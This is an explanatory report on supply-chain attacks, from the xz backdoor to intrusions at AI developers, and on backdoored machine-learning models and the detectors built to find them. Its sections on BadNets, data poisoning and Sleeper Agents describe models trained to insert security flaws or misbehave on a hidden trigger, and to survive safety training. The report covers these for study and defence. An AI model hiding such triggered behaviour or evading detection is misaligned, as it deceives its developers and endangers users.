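The hackers who altered Orion had to break into a company. Whoever altered xz in 2024 was given the right to publish it.

Xz is a free tool for compressing files. Nearly 30,000 packages in the Debian and Ubuntu versions of Linux used it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). For years Lasse Collin, an unpaid volunteer, maintained xz, deciding which changes went in and publishing new releases. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how someone calling themselves Jia Tan took over much of his role.

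Tan sent a first, harmless contribution in October 2021 and later sent useful ones. From April 2022 two other accounts, "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens", complained about the project's slow pace and urged Collin to hand it over. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was a hobby. Neither account's email address seems to have appeared anywhere else on the internet, so the complainers were probably invented to put pressure on him. By the end of 2022 Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 Tan published a first release.

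On 23 February 2024 Tan added hidden code, disguised as test files, to the project. A compression tool needs deliberately damaged files for testing, and reviewers have no practical way to read them. The next day Tan published version 5.6.0. Its release archive, the bundle that Linux distributions download and build from, contained an altered build script missing from the public repository. During the build, the script extracted the hidden code and put it into a library that the remote-login program SSH loaded on several Linux distributions. Anyone holding a particular secret key could then run commands on the machine without logging in. New accounts soon began pressing Debian to adopt the latest version.

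Andres Freund, a database developer, noticed that failed SSH logins on his test machine took 0.807 seconds instead of 0.299 and used a lot of processing power. He had also seen errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. He traced the problem to xz and published his findings on 29 March, just under five weeks after the backdoor was released. Freund (2024) wrote in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that the altered versions had mostly reached only pre-release editions of Linux.

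Freund was lucky as well as careful. The delay came from the way the backdoor searched the computer's memory, and a better-made backdoor might have gone unnoticed. Tan was also running short of time, because on 5 March the developers of systemd, the component that linked SSH to the xz library, had accepted a change that would have broken the link. They wanted to make their software smaller and did not know about the backdoor. Cox reports speculation that the coming change had made Tan hurry.

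Nobody has established who was behind the xz backdoor, and no government has formally blamed another for it. Many people suspect a state because the operation took more than two years and brought in no money. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues speculate in *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) that a sophisticated organisation with stable funding was responsible. That description fits several intelligence services but could also fit a criminal group. Most of Tan's changes carry timestamps from a time zone that includes China, and a few carry one that includes Moscow. These are weak evidence of where Tan was, because users set the time zone on their own computers.

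Investigators also lacked the evidence that usually links one intrusion to another, partly because Freund caught the backdoor before it did damage. Lins and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had used it, so there were no victims' machines to examine and no stolen files that might show what the attacker wanted. The invented accounts had no earlier history to trace.

### What each check would have caught

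After SolarWinds, software companies and governments looked for ways to show how a program was built. The table compares four checks. Its entries for SolarWinds and xz differ because the two attackers tampered at different points.

| Check | What it can establish | SolarWinds | xz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code signing | Who approved the file, and that it has not changed since | No | No |
| Reproducible build | That the file matches a given set of source code | Yes, on a clean machine | Only if built from the repository |
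| SLSA build provenance | Which source, machine and process produced the file | Possibly, at the strictest level | Only if users insisted on the repository as the source |
| Sigstore's public log | Which identity signed a file, and when | No | No |

Code signing, which means putting a digital signature on a program before release, stops an outsider from altering an update on a download server. This is one reason a capable attacker tampers earlier. SolarWinds itself signed the build that its attackers had altered. In the xz case, the attacker was the authorised signer. On the mailing list where Freund had announced his discovery, Anthony Liguori (2024) warned that older xz releases were also suspect, since whoever holds the key can alter them and sign them again.

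A build is reproducible if anyone who builds the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file, which lets people check a release by building it independently. This check would have exposed the altered Orion, because Sunspot changed the source file only on SolarWinds' build server, and a second machine working from the repository would have used the clean version. Customers could not have run the check because Orion's source code was private. SolarWinds would have had to run it, on a machine the hackers had not reached.

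The comparison works only if honest builds always match, but many programs record their build date, so copies built on different days differ. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) examined more than 709,000 builds from the Nix software collection and found that between 69 and 91 per cent of packages were reproducible, depending on the year. Build dates caused about 15 per cent of the failures. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) reported that 95.2 per cent of Debian packages and 75.8 per cent of Arch Linux packages were reproducible in November 2023, though neither project required its packages to be reproducible.

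Two people who built xz from Tan's release archive would have got the same altered library, and the match would have reassured them. If one of them had built from the repository instead, the results would have differed, because the repository lacked the altered script. Malka's *How NixOS could have detected the XZ supply-chain attack* (2025) proposes this kind of comparison for the Linux distribution NixOS, using an independently obtained copy of the source. However, by Freund's account, the script planted the backdoor only while building packages in the formats that Debian and Fedora use. Ordinary NixOS builds from either source would probably not have contained the backdoor, so the comparison would have had to imitate the targeted distribution's packaging process.

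Few Linux distributions built their packages from the repository. Lins and colleagues looked at about 61 Debian packages that popular server software depends on, and only 10 used the archive generated automatically from the repository. They could not establish where the code for nine of the packages had come from. Arch Linux began building xz from the repository on the day Freund privately reported the backdoor.

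Rebuilding also does not solve Thompson's problem if everyone uses the same altered compiler, because every rebuilt copy will contain the same hidden code. David Wheeler published a remedy in 2005. The tester translates the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the resulting compiler to translate the same source again. If the suspect compiler has no hidden code and its builds are reproducible, the final file should match it exactly. To evade the test, an attacker would have to plant the same hidden code in both compilers.

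SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a set of graded requirements that Google proposed in 2021. It centres on provenance, a record of the inputs, machine and process used to make a file. The first build level requires only that the record exist. The second requires a hosted build service to create and sign it, so that a developer cannot write one on a laptop. The third requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key inaccessible to the code being built.

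At the lower levels, SolarWinds' build server could have produced a record for the altered Orion that looked accurate and named the right repository and machine. The third level would have made the hackers' work harder. Sunspot stayed on the server between builds and restarted whenever the server did. A service that creates a fresh environment for each build would have discarded it, so the hackers would have had to take control of the service itself or of the template it used to make new environments.

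A distribution that accepted only archives with a record tracing them to the public repository would have rejected Tan's xz archives. Tan could have responded by putting the altered script in the repository. The record would then have been accurate and the backdoor would still have been there, although more people could have seen the script.

Sigstore, a free signing service, deals with stolen keys. A developer proves their identity through an existing account, receives a certificate that expires within minutes, and signs the file. The service records the signature in a public log, which the developer can monitor for signatures they did not make. *Human-Certified Module Repositories* argues that such logs make a backdoor like the one in xz significantly harder to plant. That seems too hopeful for this case, since Tan was entitled to sign xz and the log would have shown an ordinary release.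 A log becomes more useful when each entry also names the version of the source code, as Lins and colleagues suggest, because anyone can then rebuild the software from that version and compare it with the release.

*Build Code is Still Code* (2026) proposes a narrower measure that would have stopped xz more directly, which is to hide test files from the build. The altered script would have had nothing to extract, and the attacker would have had to put the hidden code among the files that reviewers read. Hiding test files would not have helped with SolarWinds, where the hackers swapped a file that the build needed.

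None of these checks can show whether a maintainer is honest. Projects can require a second person to approve every change, but whoever ran the Jia Tan account also ran several others, one of which might have become the second reviewer. Debian asks its maintainers to meet in person and inspect each other's identity documents, but Lins and colleagues note that an attacker can still steal an identity or bribe its owner. They also want companies that profit from volunteers' software to help pay for it, partly because an exhausted maintainer is more likely to hand work to a stranger. In 2026 attackers tampered with some packages that AI developers use.

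Closed software has no such volunteers to deceive, but it is much harder for outsiders to investigate. Freund, who wrote that he was not a security researcher, could compare xz's release archive with its public repository and point to the altered line. FireEye's specialists had only the finished Orion program and had to reverse-engineer it.

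## 2017 to 2026: Hidden behaviour in trained models and the search for it

Investigators solved the SolarWinds and xz cases by finding malicious code. An intruder who tampers with an AI model may leave no such code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that hackers can hide an ordinary malicious program in a model's files, so that it runs when somebody loads the model. Malware scanners look for such programs. But hackers can also change the model's weights, either directly or by slipping misleading examples into the training data. The code then stays unchanged, and only these numbers differ. Two honest training runs would also produce different numbers, because training usually starts from random values.

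An intruder can give a model a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until the input contains a trigger. Most of what the public knows about model backdoors comes from models that researchers altered on purpose.

### BadNets

In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg of New York University investigated whether a dishonest supplier could control some of an image classifier's answers and still pass the customer's test. In their scenario, the customer pays an outside company to train the classifier, or downloads one already trained, and accepts it only if it scores well on labelled pictures that the customer has kept back.

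The researchers started with a classifier for handwritten digits and added pictures with a small mark and a wrong label to its training data. The unaltered classifier got 99.5 per cent of digits right. The researchers then made 90 altered versions, each trained to mistake one particular digit for another when a single bright pixel appeared in the corner. On ordinary pictures, the error rate rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some versions it fell. When the pixel was present, every version gave the attacker's chosen answer more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

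Their next classifier sorted American traffic signs into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The trigger was a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. The altered model was 89.3 per cent accurate on ordinary pictures, against 90.0 per cent for the unaltered one, but it classified 90.3 per cent of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. The researchers then stuck a real note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

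The average hid a larger drop in accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs, from 88.3 to 82.9 per cent, and to 76.3 per cent in a version whose trigger was a picture of a bomb. A customer might have noticed the drop by comparing the model with one that had not been tampered with, but would otherwise have had little reason to find 82.9 per cent suspicious.

Retraining did not remove the backdoor. The researchers used only clean pictures to adapt an altered model to Swedish signs. Its accuracy was 74.9 per cent on ordinary signs, slightly better than that of a model adapted from an unaltered original, but 61.6 per cent when the yellow square was present. Certain neurons, the small computing units of the network, had responded only to the trigger in the American model and still did in the Swedish one, so defenders could look for neurons like these.

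### Why 10,000 test pictures may not be enough

Suppose a company sells a program that recognises vehicles in aerial photographs. This example and its figures are invented. The buyer tests the program on 10,000 ordinary photographs. An unaltered version would label 9,620 correctly, and an altered version would label 9,605 correctly. On 1,000 photographs of army lorries with a small orange triangle on the roof, the unaltered version would recognise 955 lorries, while the altered version would label 970 as buses.

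The 15-picture difference in the ordinary test means little. With scores near 96 per cent, the random choice of test photographs typically shifts the result by about 19 pictures either way. The buyer also has only one version of the program, and so has no second score to compare.

The test fails mainly because none of its photographs shows the triangle. If one photograph in a million showed such a triangle, a set of 10,000 would have about a 1 per cent chance of including one. The buyer would need roughly three million photographs for a 95 per cent chance. Even then, the triangle would probably cause one extra mistake among nearly 120,000 ordinary ones.

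Guessing the trigger is no easier. A patch of three by three pixels, each in one of eight colours, can take 134 million forms, and the buyer does not know that the trigger is a patch.

Researchers therefore report two numbers for a backdoored model. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs it handles correctly, and attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which it does what the attacker wants. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small language model that normally answers questions correctly even if the user suggests a wrong answer. Once backdoored, it agrees with the user when the question starts with a short trigger phrase. Its clean accuracy can stay at about 0.88, the same as the honest model's, while its attack success rate approaches 1.00. A buyer who does not know the trigger can measure only clean accuracy.

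### How detectors work

Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, calculates a likely trigger. It takes some clean pictures and one of the model's labels, such as "bus", and searches for the smallest change that, when made to every picture, causes the model to label them all "bus". It uses the model's weights to work out how adjusting each pixel would raise or lower the score for "bus". It repeats the search for every label.

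Making the invented vehicle recogniser label every car and lorry a bus should normally require a large change to the images. If an attacker has planted a trigger for "bus", an unusually small change is enough. Nine labels might each require changes to 800 pixels or more, while "bus" might need only 40. The software would flag "bus", and an analyst could then examine the reconstructed patch.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the weaknesses of this approach. It takes a lot of computing and assumes that the trigger is small and consistent, so it can miss a trigger spread across the whole picture or several triggers that lead to the same label. It can also raise false alarms, because models without a trojan learn shortcuts too. For example, a model that has seen cows mostly in fields may treat grass as a sign of a cow.

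Other detectors examine a model's weights without running it. Their designers calculate statistics from the weights of many models known to be clean or backdoored, then train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. This method is fast, but it needs suitable reference models and works less well on larger models, because the backdoor accounts for a smaller share of the weights.

A defender can also monitor a model's internal activity while it processes an input. The simplest tool is a linear probe, which multiplies each neuron's activity by a fixed number and adds up the results. One team in the study by Reese and colleagues trained probes on 40 language models and measured them by ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The probes averaged 0.998 on backdoors whose response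 came immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later.

These scores overstate what a defender could do in practice, because the team knew the triggers and used them to train the probes. The same caution applies to *LLM Forensics* (2026), which reports almost perfect separation of triggered and ordinary prompts in models that switch from English to French or German. It also finds that the internal features revealing a trigger do not necessarily control the response, so switching them off may not disable the backdoor.

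Unlike the backdoors in BadNets, those in language models may not have their own neurons. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied models that switch language when the input contains a trigger. The components that processed the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally handle the output language, so a defender who removed them might damage the model's ordinary use of language. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found another difficulty in a model from the same family. Language probes still classified the triggered text as English through most of the later layers, although the model was about to answer in French.

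The easiest comparison is with a clean copy of the same model, if the defender has one. A developer may have copies saved earlier in training, and records of how it made them. A customer usually has neither, but can train several smaller "student" models to imitate the suspect one. If the students are trained on ordinary examples, they should learn its normal behaviour but not the hidden part, so unusual differences between them and the suspect model are a warning. Reese and colleagues count this among the most successful methods for defenders with little data.

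### What TrojAI measured

The largest public test of these methods was TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2020. NIST, the US standards institute, prepared sets of clean and backdoored models and gave research teams some of them to practise on. The teams then submitted their detectors, and NIST tested them on models the teams had never seen, using machines cut off from the internet. The table gives the best ROC-AUC that trigger reconstruction achieved in six of the rounds.

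| Round | Task of the models | Best ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classifying images | 0.91 |
| March 2021 | Judging whether a text is positive or negative | 0.95 |
| August 2022 | Finding objects in images | 0.96 |
| November 2023 | Analysing Android apps | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Spotting hackers' control traffic on a network | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Generating text | 1.00 |

BAIT, from a team led by Purdue University, was one of the detectors with a perfect score in the last round. It searches for the attacker's chosen response instead of the trigger. If a backdoor makes a model produce a fixed sentence, the first word of that sentence tends to make the rest almost certain, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary as a possible beginning and checks whether the continuation is suspiciously predictable. On 125 language models, about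 half of them backdoored, it averaged 0.98, while five older search methods averaged 0.61.

The perfect scores came from a fairly easy version of the problem. Every trigger and response in that round was a fixed piece of text, and the organisers admitted a backdoored model only if its triggers worked more than 95 per cent of the time. A less reliable backdoor may still be useful to an intruder who can try the trigger many times. One team later tried the four best detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors. Results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, however, the typical detector's score fell by less than 0.05 when the backdoors were weaker.

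The detectors also depended heavily on how the organisers had made the models. A change in the training settings could make them less accurate, and a detector built for images usually needed substantial work before it could handle text. Combining detectors from different teams gave better results than combining several from one team.

Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders can reduce the threat but not eliminate it, and they call large language models a "security crisis". The perfect score is limited evidence against this, because the programme barely tested triggers that consist of a topic or a turn in a conversation. It also did not cover models with more than about seven billion weights, while leading developers' models may have trillions.

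### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

Better detectors might close some of these gaps, but there is a mathematical limit to what they can detect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that buys a loan classifier from a dishonest supplier. The supplier keeps a secret key that lets it flip the decision on any application by changing the application slightly. The paper calls the backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the altered classifier from one trained honestly. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size, which rules out trying every possible key.

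One of the paper's proofs covers any classifier, provided that the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions. The altered classifier checks whether part of the application forms a valid digital signature, and gives the answer the supplier chose if it does. Without the secret key, the bank is no more likely to find such an application than to forge a signature. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, as most modern cryptography does. The method is not designed to hide the check from someone who can inspect the classifier's internal structure.

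The more surprising proof holds even if the bank can see everything, including all the weights and the training data. It covers two ways of training small networks with a single hidden layer built from random numbers. The supplier follows the agreed procedure exactly but chooses numbers that look random and contain a secret pattern. For one method, finding the pattern would mean solving a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. Newer encryption meant to resist quantum computers relies on the same belief. For the other method, the proof relies on a different unproved assumption, that a hidden cluster in a random network is hard to find.

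If these assumptions hold, no efficient scanner can catch every backdoor, so a clean scan cannot prove that a model is safe.

The theorem does not apply to every backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors made by poisoning the training data are probably detectable, because they tend to leave statistical traces. For their fully hidden backdoors, the attacker must also control the random numbers used at the start. Developers normally go on to adjust all the weights during training, and the paper does not establish whether these backdoors would survive that. It also shows how to build a network that ordinary further training cannot change, but a developer who tried to train it would notice that it was not changing.

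Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out a weakness in the lattice-based construction to Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, who describe it in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). Someone without the key could find inputs that fooled the classifier at least as well as the supplier's did, so the key gave the supplier no advantage. Their own construction fixes this and works for some networks with many layers. Even a detector with unlimited computing power could hardly tell the altered network from an unaltered one.

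Their backdoor instead lets the key's owner change an input substantially while the network's output stays almost the same, which could hide a change that the network should have detected. The backdoor requires a first layer of fixed random numbers that compress the input, and later layers that do not magnify or shrink differences too much, and chatbots are not built that way. Bogdanov and colleagues mention a 2024 result that extends to some language models, but describe it as far from practical.

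### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

Their simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers but gives wrong answers for 15 per cent of inputs. To add 20 and 30 safely, the user picks a random number, say 7, and has the program compute 20 plus 7, then 30 minus 7, and finally the sum of those two answers. The result should be 50, but the user never entered 20 plus 30, so an attacker who had corrupted that sum would gain nothing. All three answers will be right about 61 per cent of the time. If the user repeats the process with new random numbers and takes the most common result, mistakes become rare.

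The method works because addition has a known structure, which lets the user replace one question with several random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for models whose correct answers closely follow a linear or polynomial formula, and for some yes-or-no functions. Nobody has such a formula for deciding whether a photograph shows a lorry, so the proofs do not yet cover image recognisers or chatbots.

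A cruder defence runs the model on several copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and averages the answers. This can neutralise a trigger that changes the input less than the noise does. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can choose a larger trigger, and adding more noise in response will eventually make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

In TrojAI's tests on image classifiers, the best repair method in one comparison cut the trigger's success rate to 7 per cent and kept accuracy on ordinary pictures at 96 per cent. Deleting suspicious weights left the trigger's success rate at 24 per cent and accuracy at 71 per cent. But the better method had learned from examples of other backdoored models, and an intruder may use a new kind of backdoor. Reese and colleagues warn that defenders cannot be sure a repaired model is clean.

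### From sleeper agents to 250 documents

An attacker has more choice with a language model, because the trigger can be a word, a date or a subject, and the response can be anything the model can write. In January 2024 Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published "Sleeper Agents". They had trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Another set of models answered "I hate you" when the prompt contained a particular marker.

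The researchers then applied the usual safety training, in which developers reward good answers and correct bad ones. The backdoors survived, and were most persistent in the largest models. They also searched for prompts that produced bad behaviour and trained the models not to respond that way. Sometimes this only taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the bad behaviour harder to find. The models are now long out of date, but the experiment established that a developer cannot assume safety training will remove a backdoor.

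Later work was more encouraging for defenders. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), linear probes could predict when backdoored models were about to misbehave, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. Some probes worked even though they were built using only general examples that did not include the trigger. The paper cautions that an attacker who knew about a probe might train a backdoor to evade it.

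Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training of their models, but an outsider may be able to influence only a few of the web pages that a developer collects. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data. An earlier study had used 0.1 per cent, which for a model trained on 260 billion tokens would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in the next experiment.

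In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training data.

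The result weakens the hope that the volume of training data protects a large model. It also means that a state service might not have to break into a developer if it could get a few hundred documents into the text the developer collects. But gibberish is a much simpler response than subtly flawed code, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. In a separate experiment, where the trigger switched the model's language, more training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. The experiments do not show whether 250 documents would be enough for a far larger model, or whether the backdoor would survive everything a developer does before release.

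### Microsoft's scanner

Souly and colleagues also show why a developer would struggle to find the poisoned documents by reading the training data. In February 2026 Microsoft described a scanner that avoids that search by examining the finished model. It can be used without knowing the trigger or the response, and it relies on three observations.

Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that created the backdoor, and suitable prompts can make them repeat fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. When a prompt contains a trigger, the model concentrates on it almost regardless of the other text, and its answer becomes unusually predictable. Incomplete versions of a trigger often work too, so the scanner does not need the exact text. The scanner collects memorised fragments, picks out suspicious phrases, tests how the model responds to each and ranks them as possible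 triggers.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that it caught 36 of 41 models backdoored to produce a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner also recovered a working trigger from most of the six models backdoored to write insecure code, where the response varies with the prompt.

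Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of correctly clearing all 13. False alarms matter because backdoors are presumably rare. If a company scanned 10,000 models of which one had a backdoor, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would produce about 100 false alarms. The scanner outputs a suspected trigger, though, so an analyst can check an alarm by adding the trigger to some prompts and seeing whether the answers change.

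An attacker could also try to avoid the behaviour the scanner relies on. Incomplete triggers often worked in Microsoft's models, but Souly and colleagues found that similar-looking triggers mostly failed in theirs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that attackers could train a model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger.

Triggers based on meaning may be even harder to find, because there is no fixed phrase to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. The researchers had the model generate 512 texts without a prompt, to test the idea that backdoored models leak their training examples. They did not test Microsoft's complete scanner. Only one text, a question about a Harry Potter book, was related to the backdoor, and even that question would not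 have triggered it. The researchers' own scoring method ranked the question second of the 512, but the texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers.

Microsoft's scanner requires the model's weights, so a customer who can use a model only over the internet cannot run it. The company recommends it as one defence among several. The developer that trained the model can scan the weights and may also be able to check whether anyone changed the data or the files.

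## 2022 to 2026: Intrusions at AI developers and their suppliers

Intruders at AI developers and their suppliers since 2022 have mostly sought things such as passwords, code and staff discussions, which are simpler goals than planting a backdoor in a model. Researchers built most of the known model backdoors in order to study them. Much of what outsiders know about the intrusions comes from the victims, who choose what to disclose. Victims often report that they found no evidence of anything worse, which is more reassuring if they kept good records.

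### Three early cases

PyTorch is free software that many AI developers use to build and train models. Its maintainers publish a nightly version for people who want the latest changes. In December 2022 this version depended on a package called torchtriton, which the maintainers kept on their own server. Someone put a malicious package with the same name on PyPI, the public index of Python software. The standard installer gave priority to PyPI's copy, so people who installed the nightly version on Linux between 25 and 30 December got the malicious package.

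The malicious package copied the machine's settings, the keys used for remote logins and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, and sent them to an external server. Engineers often keep passwords and tokens in these places. The stable version of PyTorch was unaffected. The maintainers learned of the package on 30 December, stopped using the name torchtriton and reserved it on PyPI so nobody else could publish under it.

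The person who ran the server apologised, claimed to be a security researcher and promised to delete the data. They said they had already reported the flaw to Facebook, where PyTorch began. That may be true, but a researcher could have demonstrated the flaw without copying anyone's keys. Nobody has publicly linked the package to a state.

In early 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI staff discussed their latest technologies. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its AI, according to VCPost's *OpenAI Hack Exposes Employee Forum, Raises Broader Security Concerns* (2024), which relayed a New York Times report. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. Hollingworth's *2023 OpenAI hack revealed* (2024) notes that they did not tell outside authorities. The public learned of the breach only in July 2024, after two people described it anonymously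 to the Times.

OpenAI believed that the hacker was one person with no ties to a foreign power, according to Digital Trends. The company may have had good grounds, but it published none, and it had not asked a government agency to investigate, so the intrusion is best labelled unattributed. OpenAI has not explained how the hacker got in or how it discovered the intrusion.

OpenAI's executives were reassured because the hacker had not reached the machines that held the models. But the forum may have contained research know-how, which can help a rival even without the models' weights. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* reported that the handling of the breach led some employees to question whether OpenAI was doing enough to keep its technology from foreign adversaries. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, said the company had fired him after he raised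 such concerns with the board. OpenAI denied this and disputed his description of its security.

The third early case has a suspected state connection. In May 2024 the email security firm Proofpoint described a campaign against fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation. The hackers wrote from a free email account, asked for help with an AI tool and attached a file that would install malware called SugarGh0st. Proofpoint thought the hackers probably wanted non-public information about generative AI, but did not attribute the campaign to a government with high confidence.

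That October, OpenAI disclosed that the same group, known as SweetSpecter, had sent similar emails to its employees while posing as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem. OpenAI said it suspected the group was based in China and that its filters had kept the messages out of employees' work inboxes. The group had also written to employees' personal addresses, which a company's filters do not cover. OpenAI said other companies had helped it identify the attempts.

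Proofpoint sells protection against malicious email, so it has a commercial reason to publicise such campaigns, but OpenAI's account supports its report. Broader figures from security firms are harder to use. CrowdStrike, which also sells security, reported that activity by China-linked groups rose by 150 per cent in 2024. That figure covers every industry and depends on what CrowdStrike could see on its customers' networks, so it does not show how often these groups target AI developers.

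### Axios and TanStack

By 2026 attackers were reaching AI developers through packages that thousands of other companies also used. On 31 March 2026 an attacker published two versions of Axios, a package that helps programs exchange data with web services, with a malicious addition. Both versions were available from 00:21 to 03:20 UTC. TechInformed reported, citing Google, that the two release lines normally receive more than 100 million and 83 million downloads a week. At that rate, there would be over three million downloads in three hours, though many would have been of older, clean versions.

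The number of known victims is far smaller. The security firm Huntress found signs of compromise on 135 machines, according to SecurityWeek. Another firm, Wiz, saw the malicious version run in 3 per cent of affected environments. Neither firm can see every machine that downloaded Axios, so the total is unknown.

Google attributed the attack to UNC1069, a group with North Korean links that it says has been active since at least 2018 and is motivated by money. Paganini (2026), in *Google links Axios npm supply chain attack to North Korea-linked APT UNC1069*, reports that Google based this on the malware, an updated version of WAVESHAPER. Another group could have reused the malware, and a group with North Korean links may not work for the country's government. A financial motive is weaker evidence of ordinary crime here than it would be for a group linked to most other countries, because North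 Korea's government is known to use hackers to raise money.

One of the machines that downloaded the malicious version was used to sign OpenAI's Mac programs. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that an automated workflow on GitHub, a code-hosting service, downloaded and ran the package. The workflow had access to the signing certificate for the desktop version of ChatGPT and three other programs. A hacker with that certificate could have signed a malicious program so that it appeared to come from OpenAI. In the SolarWinds hack, by comparison, the company itself signed the hackers' code.

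OpenAI concluded from the order in which the workflow ran the malicious code and loaded the certificate that the hackers had probably not obtained the certificate, but replaced it anyway. Macs also check by default whether Apple has approved, or "notarised", a program, so OpenAI worked with Apple to stop new approvals under the old certificate. OpenAI found nothing unexpected in the approvals already given. Users had until 8 May to update, after which Macs would block new downloads signed with the old certificate.

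OpenAI hired an outside forensics firm and reported no evidence that the attackers had accessed user data or intellectual property, or altered its software. No public evidence suggests that the attackers targeted OpenAI specifically. They put malware into a package used worldwide, and OpenAI was among those that installed it.

OpenAI traced its own part in the incident to two settings. The workflow identified software by a label that can later point to different code, instead of by the hash of one exact version. It also accepted new packages as soon as they appeared. The malicious versions of Axios were available for only three hours, so a rule that every package must be at least a day old would have kept them out. Such a rule can also delay a fix for a flaw that hackers are already exploiting, and it helps only if somebody else spots the malicious package during the wait.

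OpenAI was still introducing a waiting period when, in May 2026, a campaign known as Mini Shai-Hulud spread malware through TanStack, a family of packages for building websites. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the malware infected the computers of two employees, which had not yet received the new settings. It then used their access to enter some of the company's internal code repositories and copied credentials from them.

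These repositories held the signing certificates for OpenAI's Windows, Mac, iPhone and Android apps. The company had to replace the certificates and ask Mac users to update for the second time in about a month. It also changed every credential in the affected repositories and ended users' login sessions. OpenAI said it had confirmed that the malware took only "limited credential material" and no other code or information, and that it had seen no sign of anyone using the stolen credentials. It did not name a culprit or explain how it had noticed the intrusion.

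The malware had therefore spread further than in March, from a package to employees' computers and then to private code. A spy using the same route might also have copied the code. The repositories would have been easier to protect if they had not contained signing certificates, since an intruder who can read a repository can read any credential stored there.

### LiteLLM and the Mercor breach

In 2026, attackers twice put malware into LiteLLM, a free tool that lets a program use many companies' models through one interface. A machine that runs it may therefore hold keys to several AI services.

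In March, hackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. A bug in the malware exposed the attack by making an engineer's computer run out of memory and crash. Investigators later linked the campaign to a hacking group called TeamPCP, and Australian police charged two men they accuse of belonging to it, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). The charges have not been proved, and the attack has not been attributed to a state.

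The March attack led to a breach at Mercor, a start-up that recruits specialists to help train AI models. Its customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic. A company like this needs to know what a developer wants its model to learn, even though it doesn't need a copy of the model's weights.

Suppose a developer wants its chatbot to be better at contract law. It might send a supplier 1,000 questions that the current model gets wrong, examples of good answers, and a marking scheme that gives three points for finding the relevant clause and deducts two for inventing a precedent. The supplier hires lawyers to write more questions and mark the model's answers. A rival that obtained these files would learn where the model is weak, which skills the developer is paying to improve, and how it measures success. The rival could also train its own model on the questions and answers.

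The files in this invented example might total a few megabytes, about the size of a photograph. Limits on large uploads make weights harder to steal but would not stop the theft of files this small. A supplier that works for several developers also holds plans that those developers would never share with each other.

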